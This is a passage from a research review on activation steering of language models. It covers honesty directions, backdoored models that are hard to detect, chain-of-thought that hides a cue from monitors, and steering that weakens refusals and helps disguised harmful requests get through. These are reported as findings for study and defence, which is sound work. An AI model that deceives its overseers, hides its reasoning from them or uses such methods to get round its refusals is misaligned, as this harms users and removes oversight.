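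In three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 96% to 98%. Sadeghi and Becker then compared steering along different directions at equal strength, measured by how much each one disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text. The best truthfulness probe shifted the models toward true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference-of-means direction did, while the best sentiment probe steered about as well as the difference-of-means direction.

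This cannot fully explain the failures on medical questions, because Basu et al. and Liu also steered with differences of means. But a direction's high AUROC is a poor reason to expect that steering along it will work.

### Better directions and better timing

Defenders of steering can reply that the negative results come from badly chosen directions. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) show how much the choice can matter in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. They tried to steer Llama-3.1-8B toward 512 concepts, covering fears, favorite places, personas, kinds of expertise and moods. Earlier methods worked for fewer than half.

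To find a concept's direction, they compared prompts with and without an instruction to, for example, answer like someone afraid of marriage. At each layer, they took activations from the token that attended most to that instruction, and gave more weight to prompts where the attention was stronger. Success rose to about 95%. For fears, just taking the activations from the marker that opens the header before the model's answer, instead of the marker that closes it, raised success from about 10% to about 75%.

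A failure to steer is therefore weak evidence that the concept can't be steered, and a better method might overturn some of the null results. But these targets are easier than a medical diagnosis, because a model steered toward a fear of marriage passes the test if it sounds afraid, whatever else it writes. A model can sound like a medical expert and still get the diagnosis wrong.

Another reply is that a constant push disturbs the steps that were going well. Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, correct the model only when it seems to be going off course:

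1. They collect right and wrong solutions to the same problems. For each attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention layer, they subtract its average output in the right solutions from its average in the wrong ones.
2. They find the few directions that account for most of these differences, and select the heads that best predict errors.
3. While the model works on a new problem, they measure how far each selected head has moved along those directions from its average in right solutions.
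4. If the distance exceeds a threshold that they set from right solutions, they remove some or all of it. Otherwise they do nothing.

With a single direction and full removal, this amounts to setting a reading to a target value, but only when it is too far from that value. For example, if the target is the average reading for correct solutions, which is 2, and the threshold is a distance of 3, a reading of 6 changes to 2 and a reading of 4 stays the same.

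On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 53.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 61.4% to 64.8% for a small Gemma model. The paper's reported gain of up to 10.8% appears to be relative, since 53.0 is about 11% more than 47.8. Accuracy rose by 0.7 and 1.4 points on grade-school mathematics and by 1.2 to 4.4 points on two programming tests. On one of the programming tests, three rival methods lowered Gemma's score, while the triggered corrections raised it.

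The 53.0% also comes from the best of the steering strengths that Li and colleagues tried. At the other strengths, accuracy on the same problems was between 49.2% and 50.2%, a gain of 1.4 to 2.4 points, so some of the improvement may come from picking the strength that happened to do best on the test. They report no results for steering in random directions, so some of it could also come from disturbing the model at the right moments, regardless of direction.

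Liu got a similar result by training a small network to compute a different correction for each activation. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 36 out of 1,273, or 2.8 percentage points. Steering that adapts to the model's state can probably correct some reasoning errors, but so far the net gain is only a few correct answers per hundred questions.

### Which faults steering corrects

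Steering works best on faults in how a model responds or whether it complies, such as its mood, its persona, or its refusals. It can also correct a wrong choice between known options if something other than steering identifies the right one. It does little to correct mistakes in long reasoning or false answers that the model gives consistently.

The best example of correcting a choice is in Ravulapalli and Chadha's *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026). They gave Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, a list pairing names with one-word tasks, followed by distracting text, and then asked for one name's task. The model answered correctly on 32% of 400 trials. A probe predicted the correct task from the activations, and whenever its prediction differed from the model's answer, the software pushed the activation away from the model's answer and toward the probe's.

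This push corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random push of the same size corrected 21. Accuracy over all the trials rose to 75%, so the pushes can have broken only a few correct answers. The result is far better than any in the medical studies, but much of the improvement came from the probe supplying the answer.

The same procedure failed on a version of the model from early in training. Steering toward the true answer repaired 239 of 298 errors, so steering already worked at that stage. But steering toward the probe's answer repaired only 56 and slightly lowered overall accuracy. For this kind of error, successful steering depends heavily on an accurate diagnosis.

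Factual questions show the difference between making a model more cautious and making it right. Sadeghi and Becker asked their three models 4,000 such questions, allowed them to answer "I don't know", and steered them toward "unknown". This direction runs from questions that a model could answer correctly in at least one of six tries to questions that it could not. They looked separately at three kinds of wrong answer:

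- **Wrong answers that the model rarely repeated when asked again, with no correct answer in six tries.** Steering raised the share of "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 1 to 9 points.
- **Wrong answers that the model kept repeating.** Steering raised the share of "I don't know" by only 2 to 5 points.
- **Wrong answers to questions that the model had answered correctly on another try.** Steering produced the correct answer in 3% to 11% of cases, and random directions did so in 6% to 9%.

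The assistant that praises a flawed business plan could have either kind of fault. If it has detected the flaw but politely omits it, suppressing the flattery concept may well get it to mention the flaw. If it has not detected the flaw, it will probably only describe the bad plan less enthusiastically.

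## Do steering fixes hold in new settings and over time?

Researchers usually report a steering fix as an average improvement over a set of test prompts. An engineer who wants to rely on the fix also needs to know whether it fails on individual prompts of the same kind, on new kinds of prompt, in other models, or in the same model after further training or late in a long conversation.

### Prompts of the same kind

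Average results can hide prompts on which steering does the opposite of what the engineer wants, a problem Tan and colleagues drew attention to in 2024. Summarizing their work and related studies in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) reports that steering helps on average for many behaviors, but that it does nothing or backfires on some prompts, and that some behaviors don't respond to it at all.

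In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor. Models often follow such a cue without mentioning it in their written reasoning, which misleads anyone who reads the reasoning to monitor the model. The team computed a difference-of-means direction from reasoning that mentioned the cue and reasoning that didn't, and added it at every token the model wrote. They then compared the reasoning on each question with and without steering to count the reversals.

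These are the results for Google's Gemma 3 12B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Cue | Began to mention the cue | Stopped mentioning it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford professor's opinion | 22% | 16% | +6 points |
| Answer hidden in metadata | 19% | 15% | +4 points |
| Hint about tricking the grader | 15% | 15% | +1 point |
| Unethical insider tip | 28% | 9% | +18 points |

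(Some net changes differ from the subtraction because of rounding.) With the professor cue, steering improved about 30 of the 139 answers and reversed about 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the grader cue, steering barely changed the average, although it changed the outcome on about 30% of the questions.

As in the patient-message study, a random disturbance might produce gains and losses of about the same size, so the reversals do not prove that the direction meant the opposite on those questions. The result for the unethical tip is much harder to explain as a random disturbance, because gains outnumber losses three to one.

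Braun found two measures that predict how reliably a behavior can be steered, both taken from the activations researchers use to compute the steering direction. He tested 36 behaviors in an older Llama model, using questions with two possible answers.

One is directional agreement. Each training example is a pair of activations, one with the behavior and one without, and the steering vector is the average of the differences within pairs. Braun measured the cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In this example, two behaviors have exactly the same steering vector:

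| | Difference in pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Steering vector | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior A | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | (2, 5) | (3, 4) | 0.98 |
| Behavior B | (9, 8) | (3, 7) | (−3, −3) | (3, 4) | 0.32 |

For behavior A, all three pairs roughly agree with the average. For behavior B, the third pair has a cosine of −0.99, so adding the vector on prompts like that one would probably push the model away from the behavior. The vector alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

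The other measure is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering direction. A common way to express this is the distance between the group averages divided by the spread within each group:

d′ = (average with the behavior − average without it) / standard deviation

Suppose flattering answers have an average flattery reading of 7 and plain answers an average of 2. If the standard deviation is 1, d′ is 5 and the groups barely overlap. If it is 5, d′ is 1 and about 31% of plain answers lie closer to the flattering average, assuming the readings are normally distributed. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior.

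An engineer can easily compute both measures before steering anything, so they are a useful early warning of which behaviors will be hard to steer. But the engineer would still have to run the model to find the prompts on which the fix backfires.

### New kinds of prompt

Nguyen and colleagues also took steering directions from one cue or set of questions and applied them to others. In Gemma 3 12B, the effect of steering depended much more on which questions the model was answering than on where the direction came from. With the professor cue, steering raised the share of answers that mentioned the cue by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 10 points on a set of reasoning puzzles, and by 6 points on GPQA. On each test, directions derived from the other question sets worked about as well as the direction derived from that test.

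Across all three models, the effect of a direction moved to a new set of questions correlated at 0.97 with the effect of that set's own direction, but at only 0.22 with the moved direction's effect on its original questions. For directions moved between cues, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.11. The high correlations are somewhat inflated because both effects were measured on the same questions and against the same unsteered answers. Using separate halves of the questions lowered the 0.97 to 0.75 and the 0.87 to 0.41, though the smaller samples also add noise.

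How the team built the direction also made little difference. All four methods they tried raised acknowledgment on MMLU by 24 to 28 points, including one that trained the direction to make the model resolve, in general terms, to consider the hints in the problem, without naming any cue.

This is encouraging, because the direction evidently captures more than a habit of mentioning Stanford professors. But success in one setting is a poor guide to success in another. Steering cut the share of cue-following answers that hid the cue from 31% to 5% on MMLU, but only from 48% to 42% on GPQA, across all four cues. Both tests involved the same model and the same fault, yet an engineer who tested only on MMLU would think the problem nearly solved. Part of the difference may come from the choice of layer, which the team made separately for each setting. The team also relied on a single AI judge to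 decide whether the reasoning mentioned the cue, and did not check its judgments against those of human readers.

A push of fixed size can have different effects partly because models don't respond in proportion to its size. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives an extreme example, a single direction that steers a model toward four different tasks, one at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. If strength only controlled the amount of a concept, a stronger push would make the writing more negative, not change the task. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer toward one task but, when added together, steer toward an unrelated third.

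Hewitt's vectors were trained to produce exactly these effects, so they show that such behavior is possible but not that it is common in ordinary concept directions. He anticipates the objection that his vectors are unnatural and replies that averages of activations are odd objects too. Either way, the second result is a practical warning for a developer who wants to install several steering fixes, because testing a flattery fix and an honesty fix separately does not show what the model will do with both switched on.

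### Other models

Engineers generally cannot copy a direction from one model into another. Two models may have activations of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the 500th number in one has no particular relation to the 500th number in the other. To transfer a fix, engineers collect activations from the new model, compute a new direction, and search again for a good layer and strength.

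Nguyen and colleagues found that the recipe produced a reliable improvement only in Gemma 3 12B, the largest of their three models. In Gemma 3 4B, the change was close to zero on every set of questions, and in Qwen 3.5 9B it was small and depended on the cue. Three models from two families are too few to show that larger models are easier to steer.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods that earlier researchers had tried on only a handful of models. It covered up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many of these models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

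Function vectors and task vectors summarize a task from examples in the prompt, and DoLa compares the word predictions of later and earlier layers, so none of the three is quite the kind of steering that a concept-level diagnosis would lead to. Still, all three looked effective in their original studies, so success in one or two models is weak evidence that a method will work in another.

### An honesty direction that worked in four settings

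The best case for steering as a general fix is the honesty direction in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. The team derived it from 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario has two system prompts, identical except for a final instruction either to report truthfully or to deflect. The team recorded the model's activations while it wrote each kind of reply, then trained a linear probe to distinguish the two kinds of reply from these activations. The probe gave them both a direction and a threshold.

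They then steered only the tokens whose honesty reading fell below the threshold. One version moves the reading to a fixed target. The other moves it across the threshold, and the push is larger the further the reading was below the threshold. If the threshold is 4 and the reading is 3, mirroring the reading across the threshold would give 5, a push of 2. For honesty, the team used four times that push, which gives 3 + 4 × 2 = 11.

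On 112 new scenarios of the same kind, Llama 3.3 70B scored 93 out of 100 for honesty when instructed in its system prompt to be truthful and 24 when instructed to deflect. With the instruction to deflect, steering to a target raised the score to 77, and mirroring raised it to 62.

The team then used the same direction in four settings that differ much more from the training scenarios:

- **MASK** is a standard test of whether a model lies when the prompt gives it a reason to, as opposed to getting its facts wrong.
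- ***Among Us*** is a game in which two impostors win by deceiving the other players, the crewmates. The team steered only the impostors.
- **AuditBench** consists of models that researchers have fine-tuned to have a hidden behavior and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator tries to find out what the behavior is, and the team gave it honesty steering as a tool.
- **An emergently misaligned model**, which somebody had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The team gave this model the MASK test.

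| Setting | Comparison | Steered to target | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| *Among Us* games won by the crewmates | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| Hidden behaviors found in AuditBench | about 40%, with an earlier steering tool | 80–90% | 80–90% |
| MASK honesty score of the misaligned model | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

The dishonesty comes from the prompt or the rules of a game in the first two settings, and from changes to the weights in the other two. The direction worked in all four, as people who regard a shared concept as a deep cause would expect.

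In the *Among Us* experiment, steering to a target lowered Llama's general capability, so some of the impostors in the 95% condition may have lost because they played badly. Mirroring mostly preserved capability, so its 80% figure is more reliable.

The last two settings also test whether the fix survives further training. The researchers took the direction from the original Llama and applied it to fine-tuned copies. It still worked, so a developer might not have to find a new direction after every update. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. The result does not quite establish this, because steering can still work after a good deal of rotation. If the true direction had turned by 30 degrees, steering along the old one would still have 87% of its effect (cos 30° ≈ 0.87). The researchers are about 60% confident that directions from an original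 model survive realistic amounts of fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that the changes in these two cases may have been small compared with a full round of training.

### Correcting the lie or outweighing it

These results show that the fix generalizes well, but several details suggest that it works without removing the cause of the dishonesty.

In this experiment, steering raised the misaligned model's honesty score to 79.4%, above the 56.3% it had before fine-tuning on the financial advice. If steering had undone the damage from that fine-tuning, the score should have returned to about 56.3%. Steering seems to add a strong general push toward honesty that outweighs whatever the fine-tuning did.

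The team pushed hard, setting the target 36 standard deviations above the average reading for honest replies. This is less extreme than it sounds, because they measured the standard deviation on averages over whole replies, which vary less than readings on single tokens. But the target still goes far beyond restoring the honesty concept to its ordinary level.

Much of the misaligned model's other misbehavior also remained. Fine-tuning had raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, and honesty steering lowered that rate to 24.2% with the target method and 20.8% with mirroring. More than half of the misaligned answers therefore persisted, even though the model now scored higher for honesty than the original. Under the healthcare definition, correcting a root cause should prevent similar failures. Many persisted here, so low honesty readings were at most one of several effects of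 the bad training data.

In AuditBench, steering makes the model reveal its hidden behavior. This helps diagnose the behavior but doesn't show that steering fixes it, because a model can disclose a behavior and still have it.

The team varied the source of the dishonesty much more than anything else. They successfully repeated the MASK and *Among Us* tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, but the fine-tuned models were all versions of Llama. They also tested only the honesty direction in the new settings, although they had a compassion direction too.

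Other honesty directions have done much worse. According to the paper, steering in earlier research reduced dishonesty on MASK by only about 15%, compared with 60% here, and it did not work in the original *Among Us* study. The team attributes the difference to better training scenarios and a more careful choice of layer. That explanation is plausible, and it means that an honesty direction computed from different examples may not work as well.

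### Backdoors in sixteen models

A backdoor is a hidden rule that somebody deliberately trains into a model's weights. The model behaves normally until the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then it misbehaves. The root cause is clearly this training, but the person who has to fix the model may never have seen it misbehave.

In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about models that people download from strangers. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, more than 9,000 models have "abliterated" in their names, which means somebody has removed the direction that makes them refuse requests. Individuals upload most of these models. Their weights all differ from the originals anyway, so users would find it hard to notice if the uploader had also planted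 a backdoor.

The team first built a steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to make probes for detecting such "sleeper agents". Steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. They also found no single steering intervention that disabled the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them.

A direction built from the trigger worked better. But a user who has downloaded a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger, and one who did could just block any prompt containing it. This limits difference-of-means steering in general, because the method needs examples of the failure. Developers have plenty of examples of flattery, but none of a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

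Finding the trigger first does not reliably solve this problem. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tests a range of detection methods on a benchmark of poisoned models, including one kind of backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could detect that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

The failure on backdoors is compatible with the success on AuditBench, because getting a model to describe a hidden behavior is a different task from stopping it. The backdoored models were also much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Still, the comparison shows that a steering fix depends heavily on what the engineer already knows. The honesty team knew what dishonest replies looked like and could generate as many as they needed.

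### When steering stops

If an engineer switches steering off between conversations, the fault returns in full. The result is less certain in the middle of a conversation, because the earlier, steered replies are still in the model's input. If one of those replies admits that the model missed a security flaw, a denial three messages later may be less likely. An engineer could test this by switching steering off after a few turns and continuing the conversation.

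Writing a steering fix into a model's weights can also make it permanent. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu et al., 2026) analyzes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a very small Qwen model. The small model was bad at mathematics partly because it often got stuck repeating itself. Astra built a direction from short texts with and without repetition and used it to change some of the output weight matrices in the model's feed-forward layers. The small model then became considerably better at mathematics.

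Wang, Hsu and colleagues show that this edit is equivalent to a form of steering. The last step of a feed-forward part multiplies a list of numbers h by a matrix W. If an engineer adds to W a second matrix made from a direction d and another list of numbers s, the output becomes:

(W + d sᵀ)h = Wh + (s·h)d

The first term is the original output. The second shifts it along d with strength s·h, which depends on what the model is processing. For example, if h is (1, 2) and s is (3, 1), the strength is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5.

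After such an edit, the fix works without steering code and is included when the developer publishes the weights. Further training can still undo it. The equivalence also shows that changing the weights does not by itself make a fix deeper, because the model gets the same push along the same direction either way.

### Compensation by later layers

Even while steering is on, the rest of the model may counteract it. An engineer might lower a flattery reading from 6 to 2 at layer 26, but later layers might add 3 back in response to cues for flattery in the user's message, bringing the reading to 5 by layer 40. Basu and colleagues suspected this kind of compensation when their SAE steering changed no answers.

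The honesty study contains some indirect evidence. Its best results came from steering every token, including those of the system prompt and the user's question. When the team steered only the tokens that Llama wrote in reply, the fix lost most of its effect:

| Tokens steered | Constant push | Steered to target | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| Reply only | 38 | 42 | 42 |

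The honesty score without steering was 24. If the engineer steers every token of the reply at layer 26 but not the prompt, attention in later layers can still carry the instruction to deflect from the prompt into the reply. The model could then recover the original behavior through a route that the fix does not cover.

Alternatively, steering the prompt as well may just make the intervention stronger. An engineer could distinguish the two explanations by taking the honesty reading at each layer after layer 26. If the reading starts high and then falls back toward the level of a dishonest reply, later layers are undoing the fix. If it stays high and the model still lies, the lie does not depend on the honesty direction.

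The obvious countermeasure, steering at several layers, does not always work. Liu's unsuccessful attempts on medical questions included steering at five layers at once.

### Long conversations and real use

In a long conversation, each steered reply becomes part of the next prompt, so small distortions can build up. A persistent user also has more chances to get around the fix.

The honesty team tested this with a second copy of the model playing the user. In 20 conversations, the steered model had caused a serious failure, such as publishing a secret access key, and had instructions in its system prompt to admit as little as possible. The simulated user asked about a different hidden part of the failure on each of five turns. In another 40 conversations of ten turns each, the steered model had instructions to be dismissive, and the simulated user was in distress.

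Honesty and compassion both lasted through all ten turns with all three forms of steering. However, constant steering toward compassion made the model less coherent and more repetitive over those turns, while the two methods that steer only when the reading is below a threshold kept it coherent. This is a good reason to prefer threshold-based steering for a fix that has to stay on for a long time.

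An AI agent's work on a large programming task can involve hundreds of steps and text from many sources, so good behavior over ten turns of conversation is only weak evidence of how the agent will behave at the two-hundredth step.

All of these studies also tested steering in the laboratory, and none followed a fix in a deployed product, where users change their habits and developers update the model every few months. A developer could keep counting failures after the fix, as the VA did on its psychiatric wards, at much lower cost. It could leave steering off for a small random share of harmless conversations and count flattering answers in both groups every month and after each update. A shrinking gap between the groups would show that the fix was losing its effect, even if the overall amount of flattery had changed for other reasons.

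## Do steering fixes cause failures elsewhere?

A steering fix can keep working and still cause a new failure elsewhere, as some hospital fixes do. Steering is especially prone to this because every later layer, whatever its function, computes from the changed activation.

Engineers mostly look for this kind of displacement with a few hand-picked tests, such as tests of fluency and general knowledge. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, August 2026) covers much more, measuring how steering each of 67 behaviors affects all the others.

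### A matrix of side effects

The behaviors are things an AI assistant can do more or less of, such as using analogies, showing empathy, asking clarifying questions or refusing borderline requests. For each one, the team computed a difference-of-means direction from about 50 pairs of prompts. They followed the same procedure in three open models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B:

1. They steered along each direction at five strengths, staying within the range where the model still wrote coherent text.
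2. At each strength, the model answered 96 prompts four times each. The prompts included vague requests, broken code, angry customers and borderline-harmful questions.
3. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. For each pair of behaviors, they fitted a straight line to the scores and multiplied its slope by the width of the range of strengths.

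Suppose an engineer steers toward empathy at strengths −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average scores for giving examples are 1.9, 2.1, 2.2, 2.2 and 2.6. Because the strengths average zero, the slope of the best-fit line is the sum of strength × score divided by the sum of strength², which is 1.5 / 10, or 0.15. Over the 4-unit range of strengths, empathy steering therefore has a side effect of 0.6 points on giving examples.

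This took about 128,000 answers and more than 8 million scores per model. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs were significantly linked, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and a few exceeded a full point. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward clear explanations of policies raised the score for initiative (making unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points.

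Most of these side effects are not failures. Few users would complain, for instance, if a model gave more examples. The matrix therefore measures how far the effects of steering spread but doesn't measure how much damage they do.

The evidence also depends heavily on the AI judge. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first on the answers it re-scored. But a human rater who checked 15 of the most important behaviors agreed with the judge well enough to meet the team's own standard on only four. With one rater and 20 answers per behavior, this is not strong evidence against the judge.

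### Terse and elaborate answers

A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in the matrix. It ranges from short, punchy answers to elaborate ones with more examples, background and initiative.

In such a pattern, each effect is how far steering one behavior pushes the model toward elaborate answers, multiplied by how sensitive the affected behavior is to that push. Suppose initiative steering has a push of 2 and minimal-answer steering a push of −1, while giving examples has a sensitivity of 0.4 and punchiness −0.3. Initiative steering then changes giving examples by 0.8 and punchiness by −0.6, and minimal-answer steering changes them by −0.4 and 0.3. For a table of 52 by 52 behaviors, 52 pushes and 52 sensitivities, or 104 numbers, would produce all 2,704 effects.

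Much of what a steering vector does may therefore have little to do with the concept it is named after. For example, if an honesty fix also makes answers longer, some of the extra admissions may come from the model saying more. An engineer could check this by comparing the steered answers with unsteered ones of the same length. But length accounted for at most 19% of the variance in the side effects.

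Correcting for this elaboration pattern would also leave most of the safety effects unexplained. In the two Gemma models, the pattern accounted for about 70% of the total squared size of the significant effects, but only a little over 40% for the four core safety behaviors.

### Why the effects are not mutual

Before applying a steering fix, an engineer might use cosine similarity to compare its direction with the directions for other behaviors. If the flattery direction is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, suppressing flattery should not affect refusals.

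This check treats side effects as the same in both directions, because the cosine between two behaviors doesn't depend on their order. But in 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviors that significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Nearly all of these pairs had opposite signs again when Ong and colleagues retested them on separate halves of the prompts.

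Later layers can produce such an asymmetry by transforming the push. In this example, the activation has two numbers. After the later layers, the first number gives the model's thoroughness and the second its stated uncertainty:

| Steering toward | Push | Push after later layers | Effect on thoroughness | Effect on stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | +1 | +0.5 |
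| Stating uncertainty | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | +1 |

The two pushes are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0 and the check predicts that neither will have a side effect. Even a better similarity measure would give the same answer both ways, so it would get at least one of the two signs wrong.

Ong and colleagues therefore forecast each side effect from what happens to the push on its way through the model:

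forecast = (W v) · r

Here v is the steering direction. W is a matrix that predicts a later layer's activation from the activation at the steered layer, and r is a probe for the other behavior at that later layer. Both W and r come from 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model, so the forecast requires no steering. In the example, W turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.5), and the probe for stated uncertainty, (0, 1), gives 0.5.

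The team flagged the 10% of cases with the largest predicted effects. In 68% to 78% of them, depending on the model, the forecast was right about whether the behavior would increase or decrease. Always guessing the more common direction was right in 50% to 58%.

Plain cosine similarity did almost as well on this measure. It got the sign right in 66% to 75% of the cases it flagged, and the difference from the new method could be due to chance. Cosine similarity can do this well despite being symmetric because most linked pairs agree in sign. Even if 26% of pairs disagree, a perfect symmetric measure would get 87% of the signs right, because it would get one of the two signs right in each disagreeing pair. The new method's clearer advantages are that it ranks the side effects of a given fix better and covers behaviors nobody can steer.

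The forecast is also much better at predicting the sign of a large side effect than at finding one. When it flagged a case and the effect turned out to be large, it had the sign right at least 90% of the time, but it flagged only about a fifth of all large effects. Flagging half of all cases would catch 62% to 69% of the large effects. An engineer can use the forecast to decide what to test first, but still needs to run the tests.

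### Damage to refusals

Some side effects of steering are clearly failures. The best-documented one is that models become more willing to help with harmful requests. *The Rogue Scalpel*, presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, found that even steering in a random direction can raise the rate of harmful compliance from 0% to 1–13%. Steering with harmless SAE latents was about as dangerous.

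This seems to conflict with a control experiment by Ong and colleagues, in which random directions changed the judge's scores by only about 0.007 points. But that control was small, and even its most dangerous prompts were only borderline. An average over mostly harmless prompts could easily miss a few serious failures.

*Steering Externalities* (2026) found the same weakness in steering for useful purposes, such as making a model more compliant or getting it to write in JSON, a common data format. The vectors came from harmless examples, yet they weakened refusals and made jailbreaks substantially more successful. The vectors made the model less likely to begin its answer with a refusal and, as Liu argued, the first word determines whether a model refuses.

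Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested a wider range of safety problems. They applied five steering methods to three small open models and tracked 17 datasets, covering matters from bias and hallucination to flattery and political views. They summarized the side effects in one number, entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

The entanglement measure covers all the tests except those the steering was meant to change. If four of these tests change by −8, 0, 0 and +8 points, the average change is zero but the entanglement is about 5.7. The measure therefore reflects changes that would cancel out in an average, but it also counts improvements as side effects.

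Steering barely changed reasoning scores, with entanglement below 2% in every case. It had some of its largest effects on social behaviors, such as flattery and trying to prolong the conversation, and on moral and political judgments. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma 2 2B's political answers to the left and Llama 3.1 8B's to the right. Some of the worst side effects came from steering the models to answer harmful requests, which no developer would use as a fix, but developers might well want to steer against hallucination.

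These results suggest that the usual checks test the wrong abilities. A developer who tests a steered model on science questions, for example, is testing one of the abilities that steering is least likely to harm.

### A fix that passed the usual checks

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III (2026) tested five steering methods as fixes for over-refusal on four open models. A model over-refuses when it turns down harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Each method also had some way to keep the model refusing harmful requests, such as including correct refusals among the examples.

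These are their results for difference-of-means steering, before and after the fix:

| Model | Harmless but alarming requests answered | Plain harmful requests handled safely | Disguised harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

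The fix worked and left the models' general knowledge, mathematics and fluency mostly unchanged. Most models also handled plain harmful requests about as safely as before. An engineer who ran only these checks would probably have approved the fix. But the models became worse at resisting disguised harmful requests in all 20 combinations of model and method.

Goyal and Daumé III found that the activations for disguised requests lie close to those for harmless ones. As a simplified example, suppose a model refuses any request with a danger reading above 4. A question about a prop knife has a reading of 5, a disguised harmful request 5.5 and a plain harmful request 9. If an engineer subtracts 2 from every reading, the readings become 3, 3.5 and 7. The model now answers the prop-knife question, as intended, and still refuses the plain harmful request, but it also answers the disguised one.

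In this example, the engineer has correctly found why the model refuses the prop-knife question. But the same caution also protects against disguised requests, so the engineer can't correct one error by steering along this direction without risking the other. A better fix would need other information in the activation to distinguish a request at 5 from one at 5.5.

### Removing the overlap with refusal

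Steering may weaken refusals because its direction partly opposes the refusal direction. If so, engineers could remove the opposing part. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) report good evidence for this explanation in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. In five of six models, similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variance in how steering vectors affected safety under one kind of jailbreak. Removing the overlapping part also consistently reduced the effect on safety.

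Ong and colleagues, however, found that similarity to the refusal direction did not predict the measured effect on refusals in their three models. The disagreement may come partly from the tests, since one team counted successful jailbreaks and the other scored how strictly a model treated mostly ordinary requests. The number of vectors also matters. The statistics that Li, Fastowski and colleagues report are consistent with only about nine vectors per model, compared with 46 to 51 in the other study, and a strong relationship among so few hand-picked vectors may not hold for others.

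The over-refusal study also shows the limits of this remedy. One of its five methods makes the steering direction perpendicular to a direction for true refusals. Models steered that way still lost 9 to 25 percentage points of resistance to disguised requests. A direction can therefore be unsafe even without a strong overlap with refusal, though a strong overlap is still a good reason not to use it.

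### An improvement in the wrong place

A side effect can also look like the intended effect. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025) steered models against social bias. In pretrained models, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, but the aggregate metric did not show the difference.

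A bias score could improve even if the model gives just as many stereotyped answers as before. Suppose a model completes 100 sentences, 50 with a stereotype, 30 with its opposite and 20 with something unrelated. A common kind of score ignores the unrelated answers, so the stereotype rate is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. If steering turns 15 of the unrelated answers into opposites of the stereotype, the rate falls to 50 out of 95, or about 53%.

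Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning concentrates the variation in activations into fewer directions, which makes unrelated behaviors harder to separate. Even if they are right, not every direction is affected, since the honesty direction in Llama 3.3 70B survived fine-tuning. But developers almost always fine-tune the models they release, so a direction that worked in the pretrained model needs testing again after fine-tuning.

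### Less disruptive ways to steer

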